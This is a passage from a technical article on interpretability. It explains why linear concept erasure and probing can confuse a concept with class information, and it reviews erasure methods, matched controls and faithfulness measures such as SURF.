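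The random control shows that the number of erased directions doesn't explain the damage, but it doesn't show that the damage comes from the named property, because erasing a class proxy should also do more damage than erasing random directions. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given class direction, so erasing it removes on average about 1/768 of the variance along the class direction. Erasing a probe direction that mixes concept and class removes far more of that variance.

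*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a stricter control that matches the random erasure for energy. Erasing negation from BERT's layer 11 reduced the distances between closely matched sentences by 0.099 on a relative scale, while random erasure reduced them by 0.001. This control accounts for the size of the edit, but erasing a random direction still tends to remove little information about the class.

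Giving the label back can also fail as a control if the label reveals the class. In the zebra example, a retrained classifier that received the "striped" label for every ordinary animal could use it to recover completely, even though the erased direction was mostly class. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may rely on features that only correlate with the property, and they advise caution about causal conclusions.

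### Even a probe that doesn't need the class will use it

A better probe might seem to be the answer, particularly when the concept is easy to read. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this is not enough. Their theorem assumes the following:

- Some of the activations carry only the concept and the rest carry only the class.
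- The concept activations alone are enough for a linear probe to classify the concept perfectly.
- Among the examples closest to that probe's boundary, the class activations also separate those with the concept from those without it.
- The probe maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

Under these conditions, the probe always gives some weight to the class. Suppose one of the nearest examples is at distance 1 from the clean boundary and at distance m along the class axis, on the side that helps. If the boundary tilts by a small angle θ, the example's distance becomes cos θ + m sin θ, which is greater than 1. Examples farther away also stay more than 1 from the boundary if the tilt is small enough, so the margin grows. The concept and the class need not be correlated throughout the data, because a few examples near the boundary are enough. Logistic regression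 on separable data approaches the same boundary if it trains for long enough, so the choice of margin is not very restrictive either.

By the same theorem, the first projection then damages the class activations or mixes them with the concept, and later projections can't undo this. Enough projections can destroy everything in the layer.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained "clean" classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifiers had no correlation to learn. Erasing the concept should leave such a classifier's accuracy unchanged. In one dataset, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Two other datasets used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. The researchers varied how often the concept label agreed with the class label in the data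 used for erasure, from 50% (no relation) upwards.

INLP reduced the clean contradiction classifier to chance accuracy at every level of agreement above 50%. Accuracy fell below 60% on both tweet datasets. Under the reasoning of amnesic probing, these drops mean that each classifier was using a concept that its training gave it no reason to learn.

On a fourth dataset, made of artificial text, accuracy eventually fell to 50% even when the concept and the class were uncorrelated, so part of the damage comes from erasing many directions. But accuracy fell sooner when the correlation was stronger, as we would expect if the probes mix the concept with the class.

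Stopping the erasure early can leave a classifier more dependent on the concept than it was before. In the artificial text, the task was to spot number words and the concept was sentence length. With 80% agreement between the two labels, the classifier's accuracy began to drop at iteration 27. By then, changing only a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the classifier had been clean before the erasure.

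### Newer erasure methods and correlated concepts

Newer methods erase a concept in one step and remove fewer directions. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE and compares it with two other such methods, LEACE and SAL. All three guarantee that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited activations, which is equivalent to zero covariance between the concept and those activations. LEACE also changes the activations as little as possible, and SPLICE preserves their covariance with a chosen task label.

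They tested the methods on the last layer of Llama language models, which are more likely to continue a sentence about a plumber with "he" than one about a nurse. They wanted to erase this stereotype but keep facts about gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98. After erasure, the factor was between 0.82 and 0.88 for all three methods (1 means no effect). The factor for factual gender fell from 19.0 to 3.5 with SAL, 7.7 with LEACE and 13.4 with SPLICE.

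So even when several methods remove the same concept, the damage to a related one depends on the method. SPLICE isn't neutral either, since it raised the factual factor in Llama 2 7B from 15.7 to 24.3. Holstege and colleagues prove that retraining a linear classifier on the edited activations without regularisation removes these differences, but retraining can't reveal what the original classifier relied on.

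None of these methods can help when the concept and the class coincide in the data. If the data contain only striped zebras and plain horses, the stripe label and the zebra label both covary with the activations along (3, 4), so any projection that removes the concept's direction also removes the class's. SPLICE's theorem excludes this case by assumption.

SPLICE is also unsuitable for testing whether a network uses a concept to predict the class that SPLICE protects. For a linear output a · h and a projection P, the covariance with the class Y after the edit is

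a · P Cov(h, Y) = a · Cov(h, Y),

exactly as before. An output that reads only stripes would keep its full covariance with "zebra" after the erasure of stripes, and would look as if it had never needed them.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) gives a formula that sets one concept's score to zero and leaves the scores for other chosen directions unchanged. Applying it to the mixed probe (0.6, 0.8) while protecting the class direction (0, 1) moves the striped zebra from (3, 4) to (−5.33, 4). The class reader still outputs "zebra" and the stripe reader now outputs "horse", so the edit distinguishes the two readers. But every animal in the example has a stripe value between −3 and 3, and a real network may behave unpredictably on activations that no photograph produces. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to avoid such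 activations by restricting each edit to the region that natural inputs occupy. They report less leftover information about the concept than with earlier methods alone.

### Controls that match the class

A more direct remedy is to estimate the concept's direction within each class. In the example, the difference between striped and plain zebras is (6, 0), which lies exactly along the stripe axis. Erasing that direction leaves the class reader's number unchanged for all four kinds of animal and sets the stripe reader's to zero. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) similarly advises that the photographs used to fit a CAV usually need to come from the same class.

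This requires enough exceptions, and only two zebras in the earlier collection of 1,000 photographs have no visible stripes. In a layer of 2,048 numbers with independent noise, the noise in the average of two photographs has a length of about √(2,048/2) = 32 times the standard deviation of a single number, which could easily be much larger than the difference that stripes make. Pooling the differences from several classes reduces the noise if stripes change the representation in roughly the same direction in each class. Other properties that vary with stripes within a class will still affect the estimate, as in the earlier within-class comparisons.

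The next control is to erase a class direction of equal size. For two classes, the researcher can use the difference between plain zebras and plain horses, which holds stripes fixed. For 200 bird species, she can adapt control tasks by assigning a made-up attribute to randomly chosen species, matching the number that have black wings, and erasing the direction a probe finds for it. If erasing "black wings" lowers species accuracy by four points and erasing made-up attributes typically lowers it by the same amount, the drop is not evidence that the network uses wing colour.

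To match the size of two edits, she can erase only a fraction λ of a unit direction u:

h′ = h − λ u (u · h).

The mean squared change is λ² E[(u · h)²], so she can choose λ to make this change equal for both edits. Matching only the number of directions isn't enough, because activations vary much more along some directions than along others.

Erasing the concept also shouldn't reduce accuracy on tasks where the concept is irrelevant. Erasing stripes, for example, should not make the network worse at telling gulls from pelicans, or plain horses from plain cows. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* includes checks of this kind on five language tasks, and 8 of its 11 specificity checks came out as expected. Kumar and colleagues recommend first running the whole procedure on a clean classifier, one that doesn't use the concept. If erasing the concept harms that classifier, similar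 harm to the network under study is only weak evidence that the network uses the concept.

### Measuring faithfulness without deletion

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion as a test in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025; presented at CVPR 2026). They argue that setting a concept to zero may not fully remove it or may disturb others, and that the edited activations may be unlike any natural ones. They study methods that find concept directions automatically and give each an importance for each class. Instead of deleting concepts, their measure, SURF, predicts each class output by multiplying every concept score by its importance for that class and adding the results. It then compares the predictions with the real outputs over all classes.

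To check the measure itself, they scored three explanations of an image classifier. One consisted of the classifier's own final-layer weights and was therefore perfect. Another kept those directions but had random importances, and the last had random directions as well. They also applied the measures that two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, had introduced to evaluate themselves. The table gives the error in the class probabilities, from 0 to 1:

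| Measure | Classifier's own weights | Random importances | Random directions and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure ignores the importances, so it can't detect that they are random. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a network with about a million parameters to reconstruct the activations from the concept scores, and it rated random concepts much more faithful than the classifier's own weights. Only SURF behaved as it should. The test also shows that comparing the top class is not enough. With random importances, SURF's predicted top class still matched the classifier's for 97.5% of images, even though the probabilities were badly wrong.

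Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class. Sparse autoencoders had the lowest error, 0.195. HU-MCD matched the top class most often, for 99.7% of images, but had an error of 0.384. They conclude that none of the seven is faithful. This conclusion applies only to the final layer, since SURF covers no others.

The random-concept check does not address class proxies, because it compares the right directions with noise rather than with class directions. The perfect explanation in the table consists entirely of class directions, one for each output of the classifier. The calculation does not use the concepts' names, so the error would still be zero if the weights for "zebra" were labeled "stripes".
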